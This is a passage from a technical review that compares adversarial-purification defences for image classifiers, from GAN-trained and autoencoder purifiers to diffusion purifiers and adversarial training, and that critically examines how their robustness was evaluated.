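Running PGD for every image would be slow, so they trained a second network to produce the perturbation from the measurements. They compare training the two networks against each other to training a GAN. But the second network is an attacker rather than a discriminator, because it learns to increase reconstruction error and never classifies images as real or fake.

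Raj and colleagues also solved a simplified version exactly, with a linear reconstruction and one perturbation shared by all images. Suppose an image has two numbers, and the measurement records the second at only 1% of its strength. The exact inverse multiplies that measurement by 100, so a perturbation of 0.1 causes an error of 10. With $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the robust solution multiplies it by

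$$\frac{0.01}{0.01^2+0.5\times0.1^2}\approx1.96 .$$

The same perturbation now causes an error of about 0.2, but the network recovers only 2% of the second number's true value. It has become robust by discarding information that an attacker could easily corrupt.

A purifier receives the whole image, so in this framework $A$ leaves the image unchanged. With $\lambda=1$, the theorem's solution multiplies each of the $n$ pixels by $n/(n+\epsilon^2/2)$. For a 784-pixel image and a perturbation of L2 length 2, the factor is 0.997. The best linear purifier for this target therefore removes almost none of the perturbation, although Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations of about this length to fool undefended MNIST classifiers. The theorem assumes uncorrelated pixels of equal variance, so a purifier that exploits the structure of real digits could do better. But the target does not distinguish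 a perturbation that changes the label from a harmless one of the same length.

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, attacked the autoencoder's code instead of its output. They worked on novelty detection, in which an autoencoder trains on one class of images and the detector flags any image that it reconstructs badly. For each training image, PGD finds the perturbation that moves the code furthest:

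$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The autoencoder then learns, without a discriminator, to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one. The loss includes an extra penalty of 0.1 times the distance between the two images' codes.

Salehi and colleagues tested ARAE with the digit 8 as the normal class. They measured the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal image, so guessing would score 0.5. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.1, ARAE scored 0.76, while LSA, another autoencoder-based detector, scored 0.17. However, *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) points out that they attacked only the normal images. An attacker who wanted to pass off an anomaly as normal would alter the anomaly instead.

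On clean digits, a variant trained on attacks against the reconstruction detected novelty slightly less well than one trained on attacks against the code, with average scores of 96.4% and 97.5% respectively. Salehi and colleagues suggest that the decoder can learn to suppress changes in the code, which leaves the code unstable. They did not compare the two variants under attack, so it is unclear which is more robust.

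### Attacks on the classifier behind the purifier

Li and colleagues trained their purifier without a discriminator. They minimised the classification error on PGD attacks computed through both the purifier and the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they added a reconstruction loss on clean images, because training on attacks alone can lower accuracy on clean images. For MNIST they found this loss unnecessary and set its weight to zero.

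On harder images, their autoencoder's narrow code blurred the output and lowered clean accuracy, which is the problem a discriminator is supposed to solve. They solved it with a U-Net, an autoencoder with direct connections that carry fine detail from each encoder layer to the matching decoder layer. Naseer and colleagues had avoided a direct connection from input to output because it might also carry the perturbation. Training on whole-system attacks reduces this risk, since a purifier that lets a damaging perturbation through has a high loss.

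The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 MNIST digits when the attacker targets the purifier and classifier together, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. HGD is a denoiser trained on attacks computed beforehand against the classifier alone.

| Attack | Li and colleagues' purifier | HGD | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 98.3 | 92.2 |
| FGSM | 96.9 | 57.1 | 87.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 94.8 | 1.3 | 44.0 |
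| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 36.5 |

HGD and the new purifier both train on attacked images without a discriminator. Their losses differ, but the gap of more than 90 points between them under PGD is strong evidence that the choice of training attack matters a great deal. Defense-GAN, which is trained with a discriminator, scores between the two.

The last row is less informative. Because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, an accuracy of 82.7% means the attack stopped too early or followed poor gradients. An adversarially trained classifier with no purifier kept 93.0% accuracy in the same test, which suggests that the attack's settings were the problem.

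On CIFAR-10, the purifier reduced accuracy on clean images much more, from 89.2% to 63.5%. Its accuracy was 50.8% under FGSM at 8/255 and 43.6% under ten-step PGD, compared with 18.1% and 9.7% with HGD.

Li and colleagues also tested the MNIST purifier with classifiers it had not trained with. In front of three other convolutional networks, it kept accuracy under PGD between 88% and 91%. In front of a network with only fully connected layers, accuracy was 71.8% under PGD and only 79.7% on clean digits, which means the purifier was causing this network to misclassify ordinary images. When they trained the purifier on three convolutional classifiers at once, the same fully connected network reached 95.0% on clean digits and 85.4% under PGD.

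### AToP step by step

AToP combines whole-system attacks with a discriminator. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start from a purifier that someone has already trained to fill in missing parts of images, and then fine-tune it. An input goes through three stages:

1. A random transform damages the image, to disrupt any perturbation. In its main form it adds Gaussian noise, then hides about a quarter of the image in square patches. On CIFAR-10 the patches are four pixels wide.
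2. The purifier fills in the hidden patches and removes the noise.
3. A frozen classifier labels the result.

Lin and colleagues tried two other transforms. The simplest hides patches without adding noise, so three quarters of the perturbation reaches the purifier intact. The most thorough adds noise, applies four masks that together cover the image, and runs the purifier on each masked copy. It assembles the output from only the filled-in patches, so the purifier generated every pixel that reaches the classifier.

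For the version with a discriminator, the purifier is DeepFill, an inpainting network trained with a GAN loss. With $t$ for the random transform, the fine-tuning loss is the average over training images of

$$\underbrace{D(x')-D\big(G(t(x'))\big)}_{\text{GAN loss}}+\underbrace{\|x'-G(t(x'))\|_1}_{\text{reconstruction loss}}+\lambda\underbrace{L\big(F(G(t(x'))),y\big)}_{\text{attack-classification loss}},$$

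where $x'=x+\delta$ and $\lambda=0.1$. This GAN loss uses the discriminator's scores directly, without logarithms. The perturbation $\delta$ is supposed to maximise the last term, but in the experiments Lin and colleagues used single-step FGSM. Each update then changes only the purifier.

In the first two terms of the fine-tuning formula, the discriminator's real examples and the reconstruction targets are both the attacked image $x'$, whereas in pre-training they are clean images. The discriminator would therefore learn to treat attacked images as real, and the reconstruction loss would reward the purifier for reproducing the perturbation. Only the attack-classification loss would train the purifier to remove it.

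This may be a notation error, because the text describes the reconstruction loss as restoring the original. But Lin and colleagues also write that the purifier may reconstruct a perturbation as long as the classification stays correct, which fits the formula as printed. If the formula is right, the discriminator does not help remove perturbations during fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning added

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a masked autoencoder, a network pre-trained to reconstruct hidden patches of noisy images. They replaced the discriminator and L1 terms with the masked autoencoder's pre-training loss. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack before and after fine-tuning, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

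| Test | Masked autoencoder | DeepFill (GAN-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.73 → 59.18 | 59.57 → 72.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 45.12 → 65.43 | 63.69 → 80.47 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38.48 → 40.23 | 38.89 → 43.55 |

Lin and colleagues tested on 512 randomly chosen images to save computing time, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, under attacks of size 8/255, fine-tuning led to 74 more images being classified correctly with the masked autoencoder and 68 more with DeepFill, far more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-100, the gain with the masked autoencoder was only nine images, which could be chance.

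Both defences are also random, since the noise and masks change on every run. The evaluation averaged gradients over repeated runs, but averaging over too few runs can overstate robustness.

After fine-tuning, DeepFill was 13.7 points more robust than the masked autoencoder in the first test. This gap does not measure the effect of the discriminator, because the two purifiers had different architectures and pre-training. They were already 14.8 points apart before fine-tuning. Architecture alone can make a larger difference. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same purification procedure with a masked autoencoder and with a convolutional network that also fills in missing regions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.5% with the masked autoencoder and 6.8% with the convolutional network.

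The improvement from fine-tuning is a better comparison, because it compares each purifier with itself before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the masked autoencoder improved slightly more than DeepFill, so whole-system training worked about as well on a purifier without a discriminator.

### The ablations

Lin and colleagues compared the three transforms with and without fine-tuning. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent with a smaller classifier, under 20 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 1.0 and gradients averaged over repeated runs. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images.

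| Transform | Clean images | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| masks only | 93.36 → 93.36 | 15.04 → 22.46 | 16% → 24% |
| noise, then masks | 84.18 → 90.04 | 63.09 → 68.75 | 75% → 76% |
| noise, four masks | 75.98 → 80.02 | 26.17 → 41.60 | 34% → 52% |

Noise followed by a single mask is by far the most robust of the three transforms, and it already resisted most attacks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 5.7 points under attack and 5.9 points on clean images. The ratio of the two accuracies barely changed, so in this test nearly all of the gain came from classifying ordinary images better. The other two transforms did become more resistant, but they started from a much lower level.

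In a separate test at 8/255, Lin and colleagues approximated the purifier's gradients with BPDA. Before fine-tuning, the two transforms with noise both had a robust accuracy of about 71% under 20 steps of PGD. They differed by 37 points in the test with averaged gradients. That test used a different norm, so the accuracy levels are not comparable, but the gap suggests that BPDA failed to expose a serious weakness in the four-mask design.

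The BPDA test also shows that the purifier can specialise in its training attack. With masks only, the fine-tuned system kept 92.0% accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, but 36.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Adding noise before the mask raised accuracy under PGD to 84.6% and lowered it under FGSM to 89.8%.

Another ablation varied the images used for fine-tuning. Clean images gave the best clean accuracy and FGSM images gave the best robust accuracy, so fine-tuning on attacks improves robustness more than extra training on clean images does. But every DeepFill run keeps the discriminator, and none of the ablations measures its effect.

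### Fine-tuning without a discriminator

AMRM-Pure uses only the attack-classification loss for fine-tuning. Its purifier hides some patches of an image, measures how badly a network reconstructs them, and changes the image in small gradient steps to reduce this error, whereas an ordinary autoencoder runs the input through once. Dou and colleagues found that attacked images give much higher reconstruction errors, because the perturbation disturbs the network's estimate of which patches are related. The purifier then passes the result to the classifier.

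Dou and colleagues fine-tune the purifier in two stages. They first add noise to the training images and compute attacks on the purifier and classifier together. They then adjust the purifier's reconstruction network to lower the classification error on those images. Neither stage uses a discriminator or a GAN loss. As they describe it, they compute the attacks before they start adjusting the network, so unlike Li and colleagues, they do not update the attacks as the purifier improves.

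They applied the method to a masked autoencoder and to MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also fills in hidden patches. The table gives CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in percent at 8/255, before and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Masked autoencoder | MaskDiT |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over 20 runs | 78.89 → 80.17 | 83.44 → 85.41 |
| AutoAttack | 40.65 → 47.15 | 64.97 → 75.83 |
| PGD, 200 steps, averaged over 20 runs | 40.53 → 45.15 | 50.57 → 62.13 |

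Fine-tuning improved both purifiers under every attack, so the attack-classification loss can raise robustness without a discriminator. But the choice of attack affects accuracy more than fine-tuning does. The best system's accuracy falls from 85% in the first row to 62% in the last. Dou and colleagues chose the PGD test because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers. AToP's 72.85% also comes from AutoAttack on a random defence, so a similar PGD test might lower it. The drop might be smaller, because DeepFill is easier to differentiate than a diffusion model.

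MaskDiT's gain also depends heavily on the number of time steps. Under PGD, fine-tuning added 11.6 points at 25 steps, the value used in the table, but only 6.5 at 30 steps, 0.9 at 20 and nothing at 15. This sensitivity is a reason to treat the 62.13% with caution, although Dou and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds.

### What is left for the discriminator

According to Lin and colleagues, the discriminator and reconstruction losses should make the purified image natural and close to the original, while the attack-classification loss should keep it from fooling the classifier or showing a different class. On this account, the discriminator is there to improve image quality, and robustness comes mainly from the transforms and the classification loss.

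Image quality could still matter, because a purifier trained on the classification loss can learn to add unnatural patterns that suit only one classifier. Lin and colleagues observed that their fine-tuned purifier adds information to the images that improves classification. The MNIST purifier that made clean digits harder for a fully connected network to classify was trained on classification error alone, without a reconstruction loss or a discriminator to keep its outputs natural.

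A discriminator could help a purifier work with other classifiers by penalising unnatural patterns of this kind. A reconstruction loss on clean images also penalises them, and training on several classifiers at once largely fixed the transfer problem on MNIST. Even AMRM-Pure, which fine-tunes on classification loss alone, transferred fairly well. Its MaskDiT version scored 54.2% in front of a ResNet-50 it had not trained with, compared with 62.1% in front of its own classifier.

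The discriminator has a larger role in AToP than in APE-GAN because AToP masks parts of the image. A small perturbation barely changes the image, so the original is easy to infer, but a masked patch could plausibly have contained many different things, so the purifier is more likely to fill it with a blur. Training with a discriminator makes the filling sharper. This may help a classifier that relies on fine texture, but it may hurt if the purifier adds texture typical of another class. The attack-classification loss penalises that error, so combining it with the GAN loss could work better than using the GAN loss alone.

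Measuring this would require training DeepFill without the discriminator from the start, because removing the GAN loss only during fine-tuning would leave its influence on the pre-trained weights.

Speed is the only advantage of DeepFill that Lin and colleagues measured. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds, compared with 144 minutes for a diffusion model. This speed makes whole-system training practical, but DeepFill is fast because it produces an image in few passes through a network, and an autoencoder trained without a discriminator can do the same.

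## Comparison with adversarial training of the classifier

A defender can also adversarially train the classifier instead of using a purifier. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best such classifiers reach about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacks with exact gradients have reduced accuracy with two diffusion purifiers, the type that has largely replaced GAN-trained ones, to 43% and 35%. The papers on APE-GAN and AutoGAN report that their defences often beat adversarial training, but both compared them with a weak form that uses only FGSM images.

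### The two objectives

Adversarial training minimises the classification error under the worst perturbation of each image. A purifier trained with the combined loss instead minimises the average of that loss over attacked images that the designer chose in advance.

A low value of the classifier's objective, the average worst-case loss, limits how often any attack within the budget can succeed. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. When the classifier outputs a wrong label, $p$ is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the average worst-case loss is $\rho$, an attacker can fool the classifier on at most a fraction $\rho/\log 2$ of images, which is about 10% for $\rho=0.07$. The GAN loss gives no such limit, because a purifier can achieve the best possible GAN loss even if it swaps 3s and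 8s.

Nobody can compute the true maximum loss for a large network. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but a worse one may exist. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated worse perturbations could exist.

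### What each defence needs

The table compares APE-GAN with the CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained.

| | APE-GAN | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | only for computing the FGSM images | for every training image |
| Attacks during training | FGSM on a fixed classifier | a new seven-step PGD attack for each image in each update |
| Existing classifier | stays as it is | needs retraining |
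| Extra work for each input in use | one pass through the purifier | none |
| Accuracy on clean images | 90.1% → 89.7% | 95.2% → 87.3% |

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so adversarial training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD images, some learned to output the same class for every input, although ordinary training had worked on them.

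A purifier is more convenient for a defender who cannot retrain the classifier or wants to protect several at once. APE-GAN also lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with nearly eight for adversarial training. But it gives little protection, since an attacker who took it into account succeeded on every image. Purifiers that resist such attackers can reduce clean accuracy much more. The one that Li, Tian and colleagues trained on attacks against the whole system lowered it by 26 points on CIFAR-10.

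Neither method reliably protects against attacks it was not trained on. APE-GAN left high errors under attacks that change few pixels, and Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training on pixels gave almost no protection against attacks on a generative model's codes. Mądry and colleagues, however, reported that their MNIST classifier, trained at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, also kept good accuracy under L2 attacks of length 4.5. They add that perturbations this large could confuse a person. PGD may therefore have missed adversarial examples in that test.

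### APE-GAN against a classifier trained on FGSM images

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues compared APE-GAN with classifiers trained on FGSM images, and also tried the two defences together. The table gives error rates in percent on CIFAR-10 under FGSM.

| Perturbation size | APE-GAN, ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.4 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.2 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
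| 0.3 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| 0.4 | 63.4 | 81.7 | 63.2 |

At a perturbation size of 0.1, the adversarially trained classifier made fewer than half as many errors as APE-GAN, but at 0.3 APE-GAN made fewer. On MNIST, APE-GAN had the lower error rate at every size, for example 2.8% against 6.6% at 0.3.

Under a slightly better attack, FGSM with two steps of 0.1 instead of one, Shen and colleagues found that the adversarially trained classifier's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.2% to 72.6%. Two steps can move a pixel by up to 0.2, and the paper does not give the overall limit. But a single step of 0.2 caused an error of only 39.6%, so the larger perturbation explains only part of the rise. On MNIST, the error was 3.4% under one step of 0.2 and 32.0% under two steps of 0.1.

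The two-step attack caused error rates of only 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on MNIST when APE-GAN was placed in front of the same classifiers. Shen and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone could not significantly improve robustness, but that combining it with APE-GAN was a notable defence. They give no result for APE-GAN with an ordinary classifier under this attack, so it is unknown how much adversarial training contributes to the combination.

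#### Why FGSM training is a weak baseline

The conclusion about adversarial training holds only for training on FGSM images. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM perturbations were not robust to PGD and did poorly on clean images. They attribute this to label leaking, in which a network learns to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

A linear model shows how a perturbation can leak the label. Suppose the two classes are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the classifier labels an image by the sign of $w^\top x$. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which comes out as

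$$\delta=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The attack subtracts the pattern $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ from every image of one class and adds it to every image of the other. The linear classifier cannot infer the label from this pattern, but a deep network trained on such images could learn to do so. It would then classify FGSM images correctly without becoming robust, and a multi-step attack would produce other patterns.

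Label leaking could also explain an odd result in the table. At 0.1, putting APE-GAN in front of the adversarially trained classifier nearly doubled its error, from 12.2% to 23.7%. If that classifier had been inferring labels from the perturbation, removing the perturbation would make it less accurate. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the classifier was not trained on images processed by APE-GAN.

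Mądry and colleagues found that, for small perturbations, FGSM often produces nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on. But 0.1 is three times the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10.

#### Why static attacks favour the purifier

A static attack is computed on the classifier alone. It therefore targets the whole defence when the classifier is adversarially trained, but leaves out the purifier when the defence uses one. A paper that compares the two defences using only this attack gives the purifier an easier test.

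Shen and colleagues do not make clear whether they tested the adversarially trained classifier with attacks computed on that classifier or on the ordinary one. If they used the adversarially trained classifier, it faced an attacker with full knowledge, while APE-GAN faced a static attack. If they used the ordinary one, both tests were static, and neither result predicts how well the defence would work against an informed attacker.

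Some of Shen and colleagues' other comparisons may not have tested the adversarially trained classifier at all. On CIFAR-10, they left its results blank for five of the seven attacks because they had computed those attacks on different networks. The resulting images gave even an ordinary version of the classifier an error of only 10.7% to 12.5%, compared with 9.9% on clean images. On MNIST, they reported results for every attack, and the adversarially trained classifier had errors of 0.7% to 3.7% under L-BFGS, DeepFool and two of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. But in their main tests they had computed these attacks on other networks too. If they reused those images, the low errors partly reflect how poorly the attacks transferred.

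### AutoGAN's baseline

AutoGAN's main result was measured against an undefended classifier. The tests against classifiers trained on FGSM images are fairer, and in those AutoGAN led by up to 25 points when the perturbation sizes in training and testing differed.

In those tests, the FGSM-trained classifier was less accurate when the test perturbation was either larger or smaller than the training perturbation. Smaller perturbations should not make a classifier easier to fool, so this is probably another case of a network learning to recognise one kind of perturbation. PGD training avoids the problem because the inner maximisation may choose any perturbation up to the limit. Mądry and colleagues report that their classifiers did as well or better when the test limit was below the training limit.

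The 25-point margin is therefore over a classifier trained with a one-step attack of one fixed size. AutoGAN also had the easier test, since its attacker ignored the autoencoder. Lindqvist and colleagues found that AutoGAN generally became more accurate when its training set included FGSM images, so the two approaches can be combined. They did not test either system against an iterative attack.

### A discriminator on the classifier's scores

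A discriminator can also take part in adversarial training without any autoencoder. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, trained one to look at a classifier's raw class scores and decide whether the input was clean or attacked. The classifier learns to give the right label and to produce scores that do not reveal the source. With $s$ for the source, the objective is

$$\min_F\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x),y)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(s\mid F(x))\big],$$

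where the averages are over a mixture of clean images and PGD images. The weight $\gamma$ sets the influence of the discriminator, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary adversarial training on both kinds of image.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, a solution that reaches the lowest possible value has scores independent of the source. Independence alone does not make the labels correct, because an attack that swapped the scores of two equally common classes would leave the overall distribution unchanged. The classification loss has to prevent such swaps, as the reconstruction loss does for a purifier.

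The first version of GanDef fluctuated badly in training. Liu and colleagues fixed this by applying the classifier's penalty only to attacked images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at a perturbation size of 8/255, with all attacks computed on the classifier under test.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89.69 | 18.43 | 6.44 |
| PGD images only | 82.06 | 56.18 | 48.33 |
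| clean and PGD images | 83.70 | 52.21 | 43.48 |
| clean and PGD images, with logit pairing | 84.21 | 51.63 | 43.28 |
| GanDef | 84.05 | 54.14 | 45.62 |

Logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of an image and of its attacked version, so it compares individual pairs where GanDef compares distributions.

Training on clean and PGD images is close to GanDef with $\gamma=0$, so comparing it with GanDef is nearly the ablation that the APE-GAN and AutoGAN papers lack. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD and 0.4 on clean images. However, training on PGD images alone did 2.7 points better than GanDef under PGD, so changing the mix of training images helped more than adding the discriminator. On MNIST, under 80 steps of PGD, GanDef was 0.4 points less accurate than the version without a discriminator. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results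 vary between training runs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

A variant called GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to detect attacked images. This raised the success rate under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 73.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 64.0%. The discriminator therefore wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. By the paper's calculation, GanDef-Comb has the best overall accuracy only when more than 41.7% of all inputs are attacks.

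The 73.6% is also probably too high. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on the classifier but mention none that also tries to fool the discriminator. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated detectors that did well in such tests.

### The best adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. In October 2020 the highest accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard was 65.87%. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, where the top two classifiers reach 71.07% and 70.69% under AutoAttack. Their accuracy on clean images is about 93%, so they also recover most of the clean accuracy that early adversarial training lost. Newer classifiers may have passed these figures.

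Both of those classifiers trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images. The second classifier's images presumably came from a diffusion model, since its paper is called *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. A generative model can thus make a classifier more robust by supplying training data, without processing inputs once the classifier is in use.

Most purifiers that use searches or random noise cannot enter the RobustBench leaderboard. Its documentation, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, excludes defences with randomness or an optimisation loop unless they have provable guarantees, on the grounds that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. AToP's 72.85% would beat the top entry, but it was measured on 512 images by running AutoAttack against a randomised defence.

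### Diffusion purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. To purify an image $x'$, a defender first adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ up to a chosen step $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step, usually adding a little fresh noise each time, and passes the result to the classifier.

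The training loss is a squared error. The network $\hat\varepsilon$ learns to estimate the noise in an image by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)\|_2^2 .$$

A diffusion model avoids the blur that squared error usually causes, because each step removes only a little noise and the random choices along the way lead to one plausible image instead of an average of many. It can therefore produce sharp, natural-looking images without a discriminator, which removes much of the original reason for adding one.

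#### Re-evaluation with correct gradients

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, an early purifier of this kind, in 2022 and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An exact attack has to compute gradients through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. They used the adjoint method instead, which saves memory but only approximates the gradient.

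Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that this method overestimates robustness, according to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 46.84%, apparently Lee and Kim's, from PGD with full gradients averaged over random runs.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found a practical way to compute exact gradients. Their attack runs the purifier once and saves only the intermediate images and the random noise. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the gradients by the chain rule. The memory needed for the gradient calculation does not grow with the number of steps, but the attack takes longer.

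Du and colleagues also changed how to score a random defence. When a purifier gives a different output on each run, the classifier may label the same image correctly one time and wrongly the next, so they average the class scores over many runs and count the resulting label. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for two diffusion purifiers, one based on a continuous process, as DiffPure is, and one on discrete steps. DiffAttack is an earlier attack that uses a substitute loss.

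| Attack and scoring | Continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| adjoint method, as reported for DiffPure | 70.64 | not given |
| DiffAttack, as its designers reported | 46.88 | 54.69 |
| DiffAttack, averaged over 50 runs | 61.57 | 67.65 |
| exact gradients, one run | 45.69 | 40.20 |
| exact gradients, averaged over 50 runs | 42.75 | 35.29 |

Averaging raised accuracy under DiffAttack but lowered it under the exact attack. Many of DiffAttack's images probably fooled the classifier only on some runs, so averaging corrected those errors. The exact attack changed the average output, so more runs made the wrong label more certain.

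Mistakes in testing can also make a defence look worse than it is. Du and colleagues point out that some tests count an attack on an image as successful as soon as one random run gives a wrong label, which overstates the attack's success. For the continuous purifier, their own method also raises clean accuracy, from 89.0% on one run to 93.3% over 50 runs.

After these corrections, the continuous purifier's robust accuracy is close to what Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and its clean accuracy is six points higher. Its robust accuracy is about 28 points below the 71.07% on the leaderboard, but this comparison is rough because the leaderboard classifier is larger, was trained on 50 million more images and was tested with a different attack. Both types of purifier protected classifiers that had not been adversarially trained.

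#### Later purifiers and weak tests

Exact attacks are still rare in papers on new purifiers. *NADD* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a diffusion model's gradients are masked from an attacker with full access, but its tests still mask them where full gradients cannot be computed. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a preprocessing step that blocks gradients from reaching the attacker, and attributes a significant increase in robust accuracy to this. By Athalye and colleagues' definition this is gradient masking, and an attacker could replace the blocked step with a differentiable version.

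The computation needed for a proper attack is a real obstacle. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier, using approximate gradients and a budget of 8/255, left 69% accuracy on 100 images, no lower than without the attack. A second attack reduced accuracy to 14.1%, but it took two days on two high-end graphics processors for 64 images. It also seems to have used a budget of 64/255, eight times the usual one, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about small perturbations.

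### PurSAMERE

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, designed a purifier that always gives the same output for the same input, partly so that others could test it more reliably. It uses a denoising network trained on squared error, with no discriminator. Given an input, it searches nearby for an image that the network would reconstruct well after adding noise. The quantity it minimises is

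$$R(x;\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\Xi}\,\big\|x-\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+\sigma\Xi=x+\sigma\Xi]\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\Xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ its size, and the inner expectation is the ideal denoiser's output for the noisy image. For small $\sigma$, Hoang and colleagues show that

$$R(x;\sigma)\approx n+\sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s(x),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $s(x)$ is the gradient of the log probability density of natural images. The middle term is smallest where the density is flat, which could be a peak or a trough. The last term is negative near a peak and positive near a trough, so minimising $R$ favours peaks. For a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, $s(x)=-x$ and $R\approx1+\sigma^2(x^2-2)$, which is lowest at $x=0$, the most probable value.

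The search also looks for a point where $R$ stays low when the image changes slightly, because errors in the denoising network can create narrow false minima. It uses random noise fixed in advance and computes two gradients at each of 232 noise levels. This makes 464 gradients per image, whereas an adversarially trained classifier needs a single pass.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at 8/255 for three limits on the L2 distance the purifier may move an image. The adaptive attack runs the real purifier with its fixed random numbers, but computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, which is the simplest form of BPDA.

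| Limit on purification | Clean images | Static PGD | Adaptive attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

The best diffusion purifier in the comparison had 39.16% accuracy under the adaptive attack. A 200-step attack on 1,000 images lowered PurSAMERE's accuracy only to 67.9%, and its accuracy was 63.9% under L2 attacks and 66.9% under L1 attacks. Part of this robustness may come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues trained on both original and purified images.

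The approximation in the attack is a reason to doubt the 69.08%. If the purifier works as intended, it moves all the inputs around a peak to nearly the same image, so its output barely changes with its input. The attack, however, computes gradients as if the output changed exactly as the input does, and running it for more steps would not correct this error. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this approximation works well against simple filters but much less well against diffusion purifiers, because these purifiers substantially alter even clean images. PurSAMERE may move an image by an L2 distance of up to 3, more than the 1.74 that an attacker can reach at 8/255.

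Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because the purifier contains a long search and steps that force the image back within its limits. Those steps have usable derivatives almost everywhere, so an attack like Du's, which recomputes the search one step at a time, should be possible. A related defence, which also purifies by following the gradients of a learned function, had appeared robust under BPDA, but Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such purifier to 6.08% with exact gradients. Hoang and colleagues do not report a test of PurSAMERE with exact gradients. Even if the 69.08% is correct, PurSAMERE has lower robust and clean accuracy than the best adversarially trained classifiers.

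### Certified guarantees

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted label. The example in RobustBench's documentation is randomised smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019).

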